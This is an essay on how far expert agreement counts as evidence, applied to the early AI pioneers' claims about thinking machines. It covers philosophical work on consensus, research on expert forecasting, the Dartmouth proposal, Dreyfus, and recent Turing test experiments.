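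Lackey thinks whether Chad's agreement counts as evidence depends on how he copied Beth. If he checked her working, or at least satisfied himself that she was good at logic, his agreement is new evidence. If he would have copied anyone, he is not a rational judge of the question, and you can ignore him for that reason, without a special rule about dependence.

The first half of this is right. Suppose that Chad never changes a correct answer to a wrong one but has a 50 per cent chance of catching and correcting a wrong one. He then always agrees with Beth if she is right and agrees half the time if she is wrong, so his agreement has a likelihood ratio of 2, the same as for one of the independent pioneers in the main example. A careful reader of Turing could therefore provide as much evidence as another independent opinion. Shannon seems to have been such a reader, since a blind follower is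 unlikely to have thought of the two conditions that he attached to Turing's argument.

Barnett answers the second half of Lackey's argument with an example about telling the sex of chickens. Dawn judges from the way a chicken moves its head that it is female. Millions of other people judge from its strut that it is male. Each method is right 90 per cent of the time, and nobody misapplies either. You should still think the two answers equally likely, because the millions are all using one method, which either works on this chicken or doesn't. Every one of them is rational, and they could have discovered the method separately, without copying or even meeting one another.

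Barnett therefore asks whether the agreement could have been predicted, rather than who influenced whom. If you could have been certain in advance that one person would agree with another, their agreement is no stronger evidence than a single opinion.

By this test, the pioneers' support for the possibility claim counts for much less, because most of it rests on one argument that Turing and Shannon shared. Anyone who accepted Turing's mathematics and thought the brain was a machine was almost bound to conclude that a computer could imitate it, even if he had never spoken to Turing. If the brain does something that no computer can imitate, they were all wrong for the same reason.

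How much the pioneers' agreement proves depends on how they came to believe that the brain is a machine. Hobbes had believed something like it three centuries earlier, and a scientifically minded person in 1950 might well have believed it whether or not it was true in the sense the argument needs. The pioneers' skill with computers gave them no special insight into whether it was true. Some of them had other grounds for optimism, such as programs that played checkers or proved theorems, and these are partly separate evidence. But the programs came from a small circle too, and they bear more directly on what computers could do next than on whether the brain is a machine.

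Later writers add even less. Barnett again imagines a student, Dawn, who asks three reliable friends for their answers and adopts the most popular one. She may be the most reliable of the four, but anyone who already knows the friends' answers learns nothing from hers. In the same way, an author who believes in machine intelligence because the pioneers did adds no evidence beyond the pioneers' own opinions.

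### Who gets quoted?

In practice, a writer goes looking for the eight opinions that the example has so far taken as given. The reader then learns only that the writer found eight supporters, which can be much weaker evidence than agreement among eight experts chosen at random.

Suppose there were forty pioneers prominent enough to quote, and each had a 60 per cent chance of believing the claim if it is true and a 30 per cent chance if it is false, independently of the rest. We would expect 24 supporters if the claim is true and 12 if it is false. A writer looking for eight supporters to quote will almost certainly find them if the claim is true, and has about a 94 per cent chance of finding them if it is false. The likelihood ratio is therefore only about 1.06, so finding them raises the claim's probability only from 20 per cent to 21. If the first eight pioneers anyone asked had all believed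 the claim, its probability would have risen from 20 per cent to 98.

The writer could repair the argument by reporting what all forty believed. Eight favourable quotations could come from a group with 24 in favour and 16 against, in which case the odds should rise more than 2,000-fold, or from one with 12 in favour and 28 against, in which case they should fall more than 1,500-fold.

We don't have anything like a complete list of this kind for the early pioneers. Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early AI publications don't discuss how soon human-level AI might arrive, so the published forecasts come from the people who chose to make one. He thinks it possible that most early AI scientists were more doubtful than Simon and Minsky about rapid progress, but had less reason to write about it. Their silence isn't evidence of doubt, though, because a researcher writing about theorem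 proving may have had no reason to mention the distant future.

The way people search for forecasts adds another bias. Muehlhauser examined 65 published forecasts that contractors for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had collected. He found that about 70 per cent came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and people Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. One of the institute's founders belonged to the circle of futurists, and the institute had created the website that published most of Kruel's interviews. Muehlhauser suspects that searchers from a different network, such as the machine learning community, might have found a fairly different set.

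This can all happen without anyone being dishonest. A historian of thinking machines naturally quotes people who wrote about thinking machines. Such a historian has no reason to quote Freddie Williams, who discussed only computer memory in his radio talk, although he knew as much about computers as most of the people who are quoted.

### When does a consensus indicate knowledge?

Goldman's method compares individual opinions, but we rarely know enough about each person to apply it. Other philosophers have looked for signs that outsiders can check in the group as a whole. Boaz Miller's *When is consensus knowledge based?* describes three that Aviezer Tucker proposed in 2003. First, the members must not have been coerced in the way that Soviet authorities coerced biologists, by threatening those who rejected Lysenko's theories. Second, the group must be diverse enough that its members share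 no bias, interest or ideology that could explain their agreement. Third, it must be large, because a few people may agree by accident.

Tucker's idea resembles a controlled experiment. If the members of a group have nothing else in common, shared knowledge is the best explanation for their agreement.

The pioneers pass the first test, since nobody forced Turing or Minsky to believe in thinking machines, but they do badly on the second. Most worked in a few institutions in Britain and the United States, and the careers and budgets of those who led AI laboratories depended on the field's promise. Goldman warns that researchers competing for funds may habitually exaggerate the strength of their evidence to outsiders. He cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of papers with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of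 those with drug-company sponsors. The study shows how much financial interests can change what experts publish, though it doesn't prove that the AI founders exaggerated.

*How to Recognize a Trustworthy Consensus* (2025) quotes Tucker's claim that small groups "can never be sufficiently heterogeneous" to rule out hidden biases. He is comfortable with groups of hundreds of people scattered across countries, institutions and professions. Machine intelligence in 1950 was an obscure subject that only a handful of experts were competent to judge. Such experts may well have knowledge, but their agreement can't show outsiders that they do, so outsiders have to follow their reasoning.

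Miller thinks that even a large and varied group can go wrong, because different biases may happen to favour the same conclusion. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, medical scientists agreed that excess acid caused stomach ulcers. A prominent researcher had published an influential paper that seemed to refute the rival theory that bacteria caused them. Physiologists thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria. Drug companies sold antacids that patients had to keep taking, so they had little interest in a disease that one course of antibiotics could cure. These pressures were separate, but they all favoured the acid theory, which was wrong. In 1984 Barry Marshall tried to overturn the theory by infecting himself with the bacteria and curing himself with antibiotics.

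Miller therefore sets three conditions of his own. The members of the group must share enough concepts and standards of evidence to be agreeing about the same thing. Their view must rest on several different kinds of evidence that all seem to support the same conclusion. And the group must be socially diverse, because the people who produce the evidence can skew it. In his example, if many kinds of study found passive smoking harmless but tobacco companies turned out to have paid for all of them, the variety of the studies would no longer be much reason to trust the result.

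The pioneers have trouble meeting the first condition, because Berkeley, Simon and Turing meant different things by "thinking machine". They do somewhat better on the second, since they could cite a mathematical theorem, research on nerve cells and a few working programs. But the theorem needed an extra premise, the account of nerve cells was partly wrong, and the programs did very little by later standards. They fail on social diversity about as badly as they do on Tucker's second test.

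These conditions suit a mature science much better than a new one, and a small group of founders could hardly have met them. The pioneers' agreement is therefore only weak evidence that they were right, though failing to meet the conditions doesn't count against their views.

### Can too much agreement be a bad sign?

Tucker counted agreement as consensus only if nobody dissented, which Miller thinks is too strict. If a hundred people each have an independent 95 per cent chance of believing something, the chance that they all believe it is below 1 per cent, although more than 90 of them very probably will.

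Finnur Dellsén, in *Consensus versus Unanimity*, argues that a little dissent can make agreement more convincing. The "N-rays" that René Blondlot claimed to have discovered did not exist, but other physicists in France reported seeing them, largely because he was eminent. Groupthink of this sort tends to produce complete agreement, so an outsider should suspect it more when no expert dissents. If the rest of the experts merely followed the majority, their support adds no evidence.

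Dellsén gives an example with 100 experts. A layperson knows that at least 51 of them accept a theory, and thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the other 49 will follow the majority. If they don't, each has a 90 per cent chance of accepting the theory if it is true and a 10 per cent chance if it is false. On these assumptions, the theory gets the most support when 95 experts accept it. If all 100 accept it, the support is only about as strong as if 86 did, because 49 independent experts would all accept even a true theory less than 1 per cent of the time, whereas followers would do so quite often.

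The result depends on those assumptions. When experts are very unlikely to be wrong, as when they say that the Earth is round, we would expect them to be unanimous even if they judge independently. Dellsén therefore limits the argument to theories on which experts might well be mistaken, which certainly included theories about machine intelligence.

A writer who cites the pioneers might therefore do better to mention the doubters, because a unanimous list suggests either that the pioneers copied one another or that the writer left people out. But the example involves a few dissenters from an overwhelming majority, and the pioneers' opinions on when human-level AI would arrive were too widely spread to form such a majority.

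In *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, Dellsén argues that experts in particular should weigh the evidence for themselves rather than rely on others. This fits Goldman's proof. A layperson may do well to defer to a good expert, but an expert who only defers gives everyone else one fewer opinion to learn from.

### When the argument is on the table

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Argument Screens Off Authority* (14 December 2007) further supports Tucker's advice to follow the reasoning of a small group. Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and the risks of AI, imagines that a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent each make a surprising statement about rocks. Anyone would trust the geologist more. But if both then give full technical arguments that are equally good, the references check out, and the listener can follow the arguments, the geologist's fame should make little difference.

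Yudkowsky explains this as a chain of causes. If a claim is true, there tend to be good arguments for it, and experts come to believe it because they know the arguments. An expert's belief is therefore evidence that a good argument exists, and you no longer need that evidence once you have the argument itself.

He compares it to a garden sprinkler that runs for a tenth of the night and leaves the pavement slippery for 90 per cent of the time that it is on. If you know only that it is night, the chance that the pavement is slippery is 9 per cent. If you know that the sprinkler is on, the chance is 90 per cent, and hearing that it is also night changes nothing. In the language of probability, the sprinkler "screens off" the night. In the same way:

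probability of the claim, given the argument and the expert's belief = probability of the claim, given the argument alone

Suppose a reader gives the claim a probability of 20 per cent, then studies the argument from the universal machine and raises it to 50. If the eight pioneers believed the claim because of that argument, she shouldn't multiply the odds again for each of them, since that would count the same argument more than once.

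The equation holds exactly only for a reader who can judge the argument perfectly and knows everything the expert knew. Yudkowsky admits that in practice nobody can disregard authority entirely. A good expert is more likely to have heard of any evidence against a claim, and may rely on a feel for the subject that takes thirty years to acquire. Yudkowsky would trust a statement about probability theory slightly more if it came from E. T. Jaynes, a physicist who spent decades on the subject, than if he had made it himself. But when he found a small mistake in one of Jaynes's books, he trusted the algebra over Jaynes.

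For a reader who can't judge the argument at all, the expert's belief may be the best evidence available. Someone who can't follow Turing's proof that a universal machine exists should accept it, because generations of mathematicians have checked it and any of them would have been glad to find an error. But Turing assumed that the brain is a machine and offered no proof, so his belief in that premise isn't evidence of a proof the reader can't follow.

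Goldman suggests that a novice can also learn from watching experts argue. If one expert keeps answering the other's points and the other never manages a reply, the first probably knows more, even if the novice can't tell whether the answers are correct. In the 1961 panel discussion, Pierce met McCarthy's criticism with a long series of specific replies, according to Muehlhauser. By Goldman's test that counts in Pierce's favour, but only weakly, since a practised debater can sound well informed about almost anything, as Goldman warns.

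An expert's opinion adds the most evidence when it rests on judgement that the expert can't fully put into words, such as a sense of how hard a problem will be. Nobody can check such a judgement by reading the argument for it, because the expert can state little of that argument. Goldman thinks the novice's best guide may then be the expert's track record, since anyone can check a prediction once its date has passed.

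## Were the pioneers experts on the future of their machines?

The people who built the first computers had excellent track records as builders, but in 1950 they had none as forecasters of machine intelligence, because none of the dates they would name had yet arrived. The halo effect, our tendency to assume that someone who is impressive in one way is impressive in others, makes it easy to credit them with both skills. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) suggests a remedy for predictions by people speaking outside their own field, which is to imagine the same prediction coming from the Archbishop of Canterbury or the Unabomber and ask whether it is still convincing.

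Whether the pioneers need this treatment depends on whether forecasting AI was part of their field. They knew more about computers than anyone else, but even the best-informed people forecast badly on some subjects.

### When experts judge well

Psychologists who studied clinicians formed a low opinion of experts, while those who studied physicists formed a high one. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, attributed this difference to the kind of work the experts did. Experts do well when the thing they judge stays the same, similar cases recur, they soon learn whether they were right, and they can break the problem into parts. They do badly when these conditions are missing.

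Weather forecasters, professional bridge players and bookmakers are good at putting probabilities on events, and all of them soon learn the outcomes. *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment* (1997) analysed forecasts of temperature and of rain or snow, and found that accuracy differed much more between tasks than between forecasters. The predictability of a task was a fairly good guide to how accurate its forecasts would be.

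Investment managers get plenty of feedback too, yet they forecast poorly. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, suggest this is probably because people learn from experience only if the task is itself predictable. Kahneman and Klein, psychologists who had started from opposite views of expert intuition, similarly agreed in 2009 that intuition deserves trust when the environment has regularities to learn and the expert has had enough practice to learn them. Chess meets both conditions. They cite an estimate, by Herbert Simon and another researcher, that a master can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns of pieces at sight after about ten years of serious play. Nobody, Simon included, could have had ten years of comparable practice at forecasting machine intelligence.

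Shanteau's list has ten items. Seven of them show how differently the pioneers were placed in their two roles:

| What helps experts | Programming a computer in the 1950s | Forecasting human-level AI in the 1950s |
|---|---|---|
| Quick feedback | Usually within days | None for decades |
| Repetition | Many programs, many runs | A single event |
| A stable subject | The machine followed fixed rules | Machines, methods and funding kept changing |
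| A problem that divides into parts | Programmers could test each part | Researchers could list parts, but not say how hard each was |
| Objective analysis | Anyone could check the answer | Mostly personal judgement |
| Agreement on what they are judging | Largely | No agreed meaning of "intelligence" |
| Tolerance of some errors | Little: one wrong instruction could ruin a run | Yes |

The last row is the only clear advantage that Armstrong and colleagues find for people who forecast when AI will arrive. The first row is probably the most serious handicap. Over a forty-year career, a weather forecaster who makes one forecast every working day sees about 10,000 results, while a researcher who forecasts twenty years ahead sees two, the second at retirement.

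The political psychologist Philip Tetlock tested forecasters in a field where feedback is also slow and confusing. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected forecasts over many years from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. They did little better than well-informed people from other specialities, and worse than simple statistical rules. The more famous experts tended to be less accurate, and those who explained everything by one big idea did worse than those who drew on many. A computer designer probably knows more about what computers will be like next year than a political scientist knows about which wars will happen. But this advantage shrinks as forecasts look further ahead and depend more on things nobody has invented yet.

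An expert may also learn little from feedback. In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil published a book with many predictions for 2009. Armstrong and colleagues split these into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to assess them in random order. Of the volunteers' verdicts, 42 per cent were true or weakly true, which Armstrong and colleagues call impressive because many of the statements were quite specific. Two reviews that Kurzweil had commissioned gave him 102 out of 108 and 127 out of 147. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that his model, which extended existing trends in computing, deserves more trust than his judgement.

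### The database of 257 predictions

Armstrong and colleagues also examined published forecasts. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had searched the online literature on behalf of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and found 257 predictions about AI from 1950 to 2012. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI, which Armstrong's team defined as a machine that can match human thinking.

The researchers excluded dates beyond 2100 and found that the experts' dates had a standard deviation (a measure of spread around the average) of 26 years, compared with 27 for everyone else. The dates showed no sign of converging. Over a third of all the forecasts put AI 15 to 25 years after the time of writing, and this pattern held for experts, non-experts and forecasts that had already failed. The study found no evidence for the popular suspicion that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from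 death.

The researchers took all this as evidence that experts predict AI no better than anyone else. The figures do show that the experts as a group did badly, and we don't even need to know when human-level AI will arrive. For any set of forecasts of one date,

average squared error = (standard deviation)² + (average forecast − true date)²

The last term can't be negative, so the experts' typical error (the square root of the left-hand side) must be at least 26 years, whatever the true date is.

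But groups with equal spreads can differ in accuracy. One group's dates might centre on 2030 and another's on 2060, and one group would then be much nearer the truth. In 2014 nobody could say which, since many of the dates were still in the future. Part of the spread also comes from people writing at different times. If everyone had said "twenty years from now", and their forecasts had appeared at an even rate from 1950 to 2012, the dates would still have had a standard deviation of about 18 years.

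The database also contains very little evidence about the pioneers themselves. The 65 forecasts that Muehlhauser sorted come from a version of the same collection. Only five are by the earliest AI scientists, and three date from between 1971 and 1992. Comparing experts with non-experts therefore mostly means comparing people who wrote when the field was already decades old. The comparison gives us no reason to prefer an expert's predicted date to a layperson's, but it is too weak to show that expertise is useless.

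### The best-qualified people available

If credentials made forecasts reliable, the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop would have been the most reliable forecast of the 1950s. McCarthy and Minsky wrote it with Shannon and Nathaniel Rochester, who had designed the IBM 701, an early mass-produced computer. Armstrong and colleagues say that if anyone could count as an expert on AI at the time, these four could.

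"A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence" called for ten men to spend two months trying to find out how to make machines use language, form abstractions, solve kinds of problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. The proposal is careful. It divides intelligence into separate problems, sketches simple models of some of them, and points out that a machine can't get far by trying every possible answer in turn. It also considers how a machine might cope with unreliable components.

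The summer did not produce what its organisers had hoped for. Muehlhauser quotes McCarthy explaining at a conference fifty years later that "AI is harder than we thought". But the organisers had expected only a significant advance on one or more of the problems, and did not promise to finish any of them. They also conjectured, without setting a deadline, that a machine could in principle simulate every feature of intelligence. Armstrong and colleagues wrote in 2014 that researchers had still not completed any of the tasks. That is no longer a fair summary, because machines now use language fluently and solve problems that only people could solve in 1955. The proposal's clearest mistake was to overestimate how much ten people could do in a summer.

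By Shanteau's standards, the organisers were right to break the problem into parts, but they had no way to measure how hard each part would be. They had years of feedback on what computers could calculate, and almost none on what it takes to make a computer understand a sentence. Tasks that people find easy, such as seeing and walking, often need far more computation than tasks they find hard. This is now known as Moravec's paradox, but nobody had noticed it in 1955. Computers were already doing arithmetic that only highly skilled people could do, so it was reasonable to suppose that they would soon manage what any child can.

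Armstrong and colleagues also blame the organisers' vocabulary. The group understood words such as "abstraction" informally and could capture a little of that understanding in a formal model. They seem to have concluded that they could capture the rest the same way.

A sceptic at the time could have pointed out that the IBM 701 had 73,728 bits of memory, about nine kilobytes, so anyone who expected such a machine to think had to assume that most of what the brain does is unnecessary for thought. The sceptic could also have noted that the organisers were estimating their own project. Managers are often quite good at predicting how long a job will take, but much less so when they are directly involved in it.

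### An outsider who was right

Ten years later the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote a report for the RAND Corporation comparing AI to alchemy. Nothing in his background suggested that he knew much about computers. He argued that AI projects kept repeating a cycle of early success, grand claims, unexpected difficulties and disappointment. He said that people use context to understand ambiguous sentences and recognise objects largely by unconscious processes. He thought that the programs of the day worked very differently, by following explicit rules for manipulating symbols, and would not get much further.

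Progress did stall. In 1966 an official committee reported that nobody had produced a machine translation of general scientific text and that none was likely soon, and the US government cancelled its funding for machine translation. Danny Hillis, later a well-known computer designer, visited MIT's AI laboratory in 1974 and found the field growing very fast. By the time he joined as a graduate student a few years later, he recalled, "the simple demonstrations turned out to be just that". Some historians describe the decade from 1975 as a boom, but the excitement was mainly about expert systems, programs that imitated a specialist's decisions in one narrow area. Muehlhauser expected Dreyfus's report to be poor, but after reading it he thought its criticisms of 1960s methods were largely correct, for roughly the right reasons.

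One reader of *AI prediction case study 2*, an online version of the Dreyfus case, questioned whether Dreyfus had shown skill, calling him a stopped clock. If Dreyfus would have answered "never" to any question about what computers would do, he was bound to look wise whenever progress was slow, and his doubts had a likelihood ratio of 1. The reply was that Dreyfus had also correctly explained why the programs would fail. That is a good answer, because AI researchers could have checked his explanations in 1965 without trusting him. Muehlhauser found that they hardly responded, and that they often misrepresented him when they did.

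Dreyfus's success doesn't show that outsiders are generally better forecasters. Mortimer Taube, a librarian, attacked AI in a 1961 book that relied heavily on Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal logic. As Muehlhauser points out, Taube never seems to explain why the theorem should stop a machine from being intelligent when it doesn't stop a brain. Remembering only Dreyfus makes outsiders look like better forecasters than they were. Insiders weren't all overoptimistic either. Shannon had signed the Dartmouth proposal, but by 1961 he was saying that attempts to simulate thought had met with only "qualified success".

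Dreyfus went wrong when he generalized from the programs of his day to all computers. He suggested that computers might be near the limit of their abilities and that nobody at the time could work directly towards building an intelligent machine. He thought researchers would eventually have to consider "non-digital automata". Digital computers have since become better at chess than any human. They translate well, and they can follow long conversations full of ambiguous remarks, which Dreyfus expected them to fail at.

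Muehlhauser partly defends Dreyfus by arguing that he often wrote "digital computer" when he meant a digital computer programmed by the methods of the 1960s, and that machines that learn from huge numbers of examples don't refute this narrower claim. This defence works for much of Dreyfus's report, but it is harder to apply to the passage about non-digital automata, which makes sense only if the problem was in the computers themselves as well as in their programs.

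### Effort and insight

Armstrong and colleagues offer a further reason why it is so hard to predict when AI will arrive. Some goals need only hard work and resources, but others need an idea that nobody has had yet, and new ideas don't arrive at a predictable rate. Progress that depends only on effort is fairly predictable. For example, the number of components on a computer chip rose at a steady rate for decades (the trend known as Moore's law) because the work of many engineers averaged out.

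A forecaster who predicts human-level AI for the date when computers will match the brain's processing power is assuming that only effort is needed. The Dartmouth organisers assumed something similar when they budgeted ten men for two months. McCarthy had given up that assumption by the time he wrote to Michie in 1972.

Armstrong and colleagues chose the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, as their example of insight. Bernhard Riemann published it in 1859, though they give the year as 1885. It was still unsolved in 2014, and they asked how anyone would predict when it would be solved.

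It changed on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model, Claude. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of an argument. Two independent groups confirmed the proof the next day.

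Experts had not expected a solution so soon. In August Anthropic had reported that Claude tried to settle the hypothesis and failed, though it proved something else along the way. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* commented that the problem was no closer to a solution than a week earlier. In October Terence Tao, widely considered the world's finest mathematician, suggested that people and AI might solve it by 2050, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. The hypothesis is one of seven Millennium Prize problems, and AI had solved one of the others in September. Even so, Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that a panel of superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, gave only a 10 per cent chance that another would be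 solved by the end of the year.

These misses support the claim that it is hard to predict when an insight will come. The experts at Dartmouth were too optimistic and the experts on Riemann were too pessimistic, so we can't correct expert forecasts just by adding years to them.

The proof also blurs the line between effort and insight. Tao had said in March that a solution would almost certainly need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas that nobody had linked. If a company can get ideas like that by running its models for longer, it may be able to buy insight, and perhaps roughly schedule it. But Alpöge has not said how much computing he used. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* judges that this result, unlike other recent ones from AI, seems to have needed the expertise of the person guiding it, and Alpöge had been preparing for years. People may also have been close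 to a proof on their own. Hours after his announcement, a Stanford mathematician revealed a 900-page draft proof by Alessandro Maria Masullo, written without AI, which mathematicians are still working through.

### The advantage of knowing what happened

Anyone who grades these old predictions already knows a good deal about how they turned out, and that knowledge can distort their judgment. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and told some of them how it had ended, in most cases falsely. He then asked how likely each possible ending would have seemed beforehand. People tended to think that whichever ending he had given them had been likely all along, an effect known as hindsight bias. The bias also affects memory, and forecasters often recall their own predictions as better than they were, so a prediction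 should be judged by its original text.

Muehlhauser tried to allow for hindsight by asking what he would have believed in the 1960s. He guesses he might well have shared the general optimism if he had spent fewer than 15 hours on the subject and talked mostly to people like Simon and Minsky. With more than 40 hours of serious study, he thinks he would probably have agreed more with Shannon and Pierce. But he admits he will never know how Dreyfus's report would read to someone who hadn't seen the next fifty years.

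The verdicts also depend on when they are made. In 1975 the Dartmouth proposal looked naive and Dreyfus looked prophetic. By late 2026 the proposal looks much better, and Dreyfus's remarks about digital computers look much worse. It is fairer to ask what a sensible reader could have concluded at the time. In 1965 such a reader had little reason to believe Dreyfus, a philosopher, over nearly everyone who wrote AI programs. Armstrong and colleagues say only that the researchers should have admitted he might be right and watched whether the cycle he described continued.

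### Clarke's rule

In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke proposed that a distinguished but elderly scientist is almost certainly right when he says that something is possible, and very probably wrong when he says that it is impossible. Clarke joked that in mathematics "elderly" means over thirty, which would include Turing, who was 38 when he proposed his test.

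An expert's claim that something is possible should be treated differently from a claim that it is impossible. He can show that it is possible by finding one way to do it, but to show that it is impossible he has to rule out every way, including those nobody has thought of, and his experience covers only the known ones. Dreyfus wasn't a scientist, but his report fits this pattern. He was right about the methods he had examined and wrong about what computers could never do.

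The rule is weak evidence, though. It rests on memorable stories, such as that of the astronomer Simon Newcomb, who argued against the practicality of flying machines shortly before the Wright brothers flew. People retell these stories because the expert was wrong, and they seldom mention the many physicists who correctly dismissed perpetual-motion machines. Claims that something is possible are also very hard to refute, as Pierce complained.

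Clarke's rule gives some support to the pioneers' possibility claim and none to their dates.

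## How did their dated predictions turn out?

The pioneers' dates should be the easiest of their claims to check, since one only has to wait. But people often misremember the forecast, decide after the event what would have counted as success, or treat a guess as a promise. Four rules avoid most of these mistakes:

1. Use the original wording.
2. Decide what would count as success from those words alone.
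3. Note how confident the forecaster was.
4. Record how late the success came, instead of marking the forecast simply right or wrong.

People's memories of a prediction are less reliable than the original source. Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* quotes a colleague who remembered hearing Simon predict in 1956 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Simon did predict this, but he dated the prediction to 1957 in *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (1998), an email to someone who had asked for the reference. This one-year error does little harm, but misquotation has done much more damage to Turing and Minsky.

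Some famous statements can't be scored because they set no deadline. In the same 1957 talk, Simon said that "in a visible future" machines would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) remarked that about sixty years later we were still some distance from that future. This was true, but it doesn't show that Simon's prediction failed.

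Confidence matters because a forecaster who thinks something slightly more likely than not expects to be wrong nearly half the time. One standard way to allow for this is to charge a penalty:

penalty = (stated probability − outcome)²

The penalty is the squared difference between the probability someone gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the event never happens, a forecast of 51 per cent gets a penalty of 0.26, hardly worse than the 0.25 for answering "fifty-fifty" to everything, while a forecast of 95 per cent gets 0.90.

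For lateness, we can compare the actual wait with the predicted one:

ratio = (year it happened − year of forecast) ÷ (year promised − year of forecast)

A ratio of 1 means the event came on time, and a ratio of 4 means it took four times as long as predicted. If the event still hasn't happened, putting 2026 in the formula gives the lowest possible ratio.

### Turing's fifty years

In 1950 Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play the imitation game so well that an "average interrogator" would have at most a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning. A machine could meet this standard by fooling the interrogator in three games out of ten, while an interrogator who guessed at random would be wrong in about five. Turing presented the prediction as a belief and didn't say how likely it was to come true. A few lines later he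 defended conjectures in general, saying that they suggest useful lines of research.

The 70 per cent belongs to a prediction separate from the Turing test, as Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who are you?*, though many people take it to be the test's pass mark. For the test, Turing started from a game in which a man pretends to be a woman. He put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the judge would go wrong as often as before. Researchers now usually say a machine passes if judges who talk to it and to a person can't reliably tell which is which, and so are right only about half the time.

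A program could therefore fulfil the forecast and still fail the test. In 2014 many press reports said that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed the test. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot, in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, says that it had not. She doesn't object to the disguise, since Turing allowed the machine all sorts of tricks. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson published his own conversation with the program in *My Conversation with “Eugene Goostman,” the Chatbot that’s All Over the News*. When he asks it whether Turing had failed to imagine that judges would ask commonsense questions, it repeats much of his question and then breaks off with "Oooh. Anything else?"

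### The experiments in San Diego

The best evidence on Turing's forecast comes from *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego. They recruited 126 psychology students and 158 participants from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human witness. The judge used a split screen to exchange messages with the human witness and a machine for up to five minutes, then chose which one seemed human.

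The machines included three language models and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple written rules. The researchers told all three language models to convince the judge that they were human. In some games, the researchers also gave GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1 the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They analysed 1,023 games.

| Machine | Judges chose the machine | Judges chose the person |
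|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 27% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 56% | 44% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 38% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | 64% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 77% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | 79% |

A machine meets Turing's forecast if its figure in the last column is 70 per cent or less, and four of the six did. GPT-4.5 with the persona did much better than that, since judges took it for the human far more often than they chose the actual person. Without the persona, neither model met the forecast among the students, who were harder to fool than the Prolific volunteers. But Turing predicted what people would be able to program a computer to do, so he can't have meant to rule out detailed instructions like the persona.

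The typical five-minute game had only eight messages. For the journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), Jones and Bergen ran another 396 games of fifteen minutes each. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4.5, won 59 per cent of its games, LLaMa-3.1 won 56 per cent and ELIZA won 17 per cent.

The 2025 experiment is the safer choice for dating when a machine first reached Turing's threshold. In an earlier public experiment, reported in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, Jones and Bergen (2023) found that judges took GPT-4 for a person in 49.7 per cent of games when it had the best prompt. But those judges spoke to only one partner at a time, and they called real people human in just 66 per cent of games. Turing had described a judge who compares two players, which is usually harder for the machine. Using the 2025 date, his forecast was 25 years late, since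 the result took 75 years instead of the 50 he predicted, a ratio of 1.5.

The ELIZA result should make us cautious about praising or blaming Turing for the date. ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, won 20 of its 73 games with the Prolific volunteers, and two more wins would have taken it past Turing's 30 per cent line. With the students, it won only 18 per cent. Some judges chose ELIZA because it was rude or sarcastic, which they didn't expect of an AI, and people in 2000 might not have reasoned that way. But the difference between the two groups shows how much the forecast depends on who counts as an "average interrogator", which Turing didn't specify.

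Turing specified a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits, or 125 megabytes, roughly 6,000 times that of the Manchester computer he was using. The largest version of LLaMa-3.1, which was used in the experiment, contains 405 billion numbers. At 16 binary digits each, they take up about 6,500 times as much memory as Turing expected. Read strictly, his forecast is still open, because nobody has shown that a machine with so little memory can do what he predicted. But he seems to have offered the figure as an estimate of how much memory the task would require, and it would be pedantic to fail the whole forecast on it.

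### Harder tests

Later experiments have mostly supported the result, though some are small. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a language model also passed in Finnish, in a two-week experiment that 36 people completed in May 2026. Each judge asked both a person and the model at least three questions before giving a final verdict.

People did much better in *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), an experiment in which several people and several AI agents talked in a group and then tried to work out who was human. The agents' messages were on average more than three times as long as people's, and human players could identify the agents with high confidence. But at least one of the models was about a fiftieth of the size of the LLaMa tested in San Diego, so the result is weak evidence of what the best machines could do.

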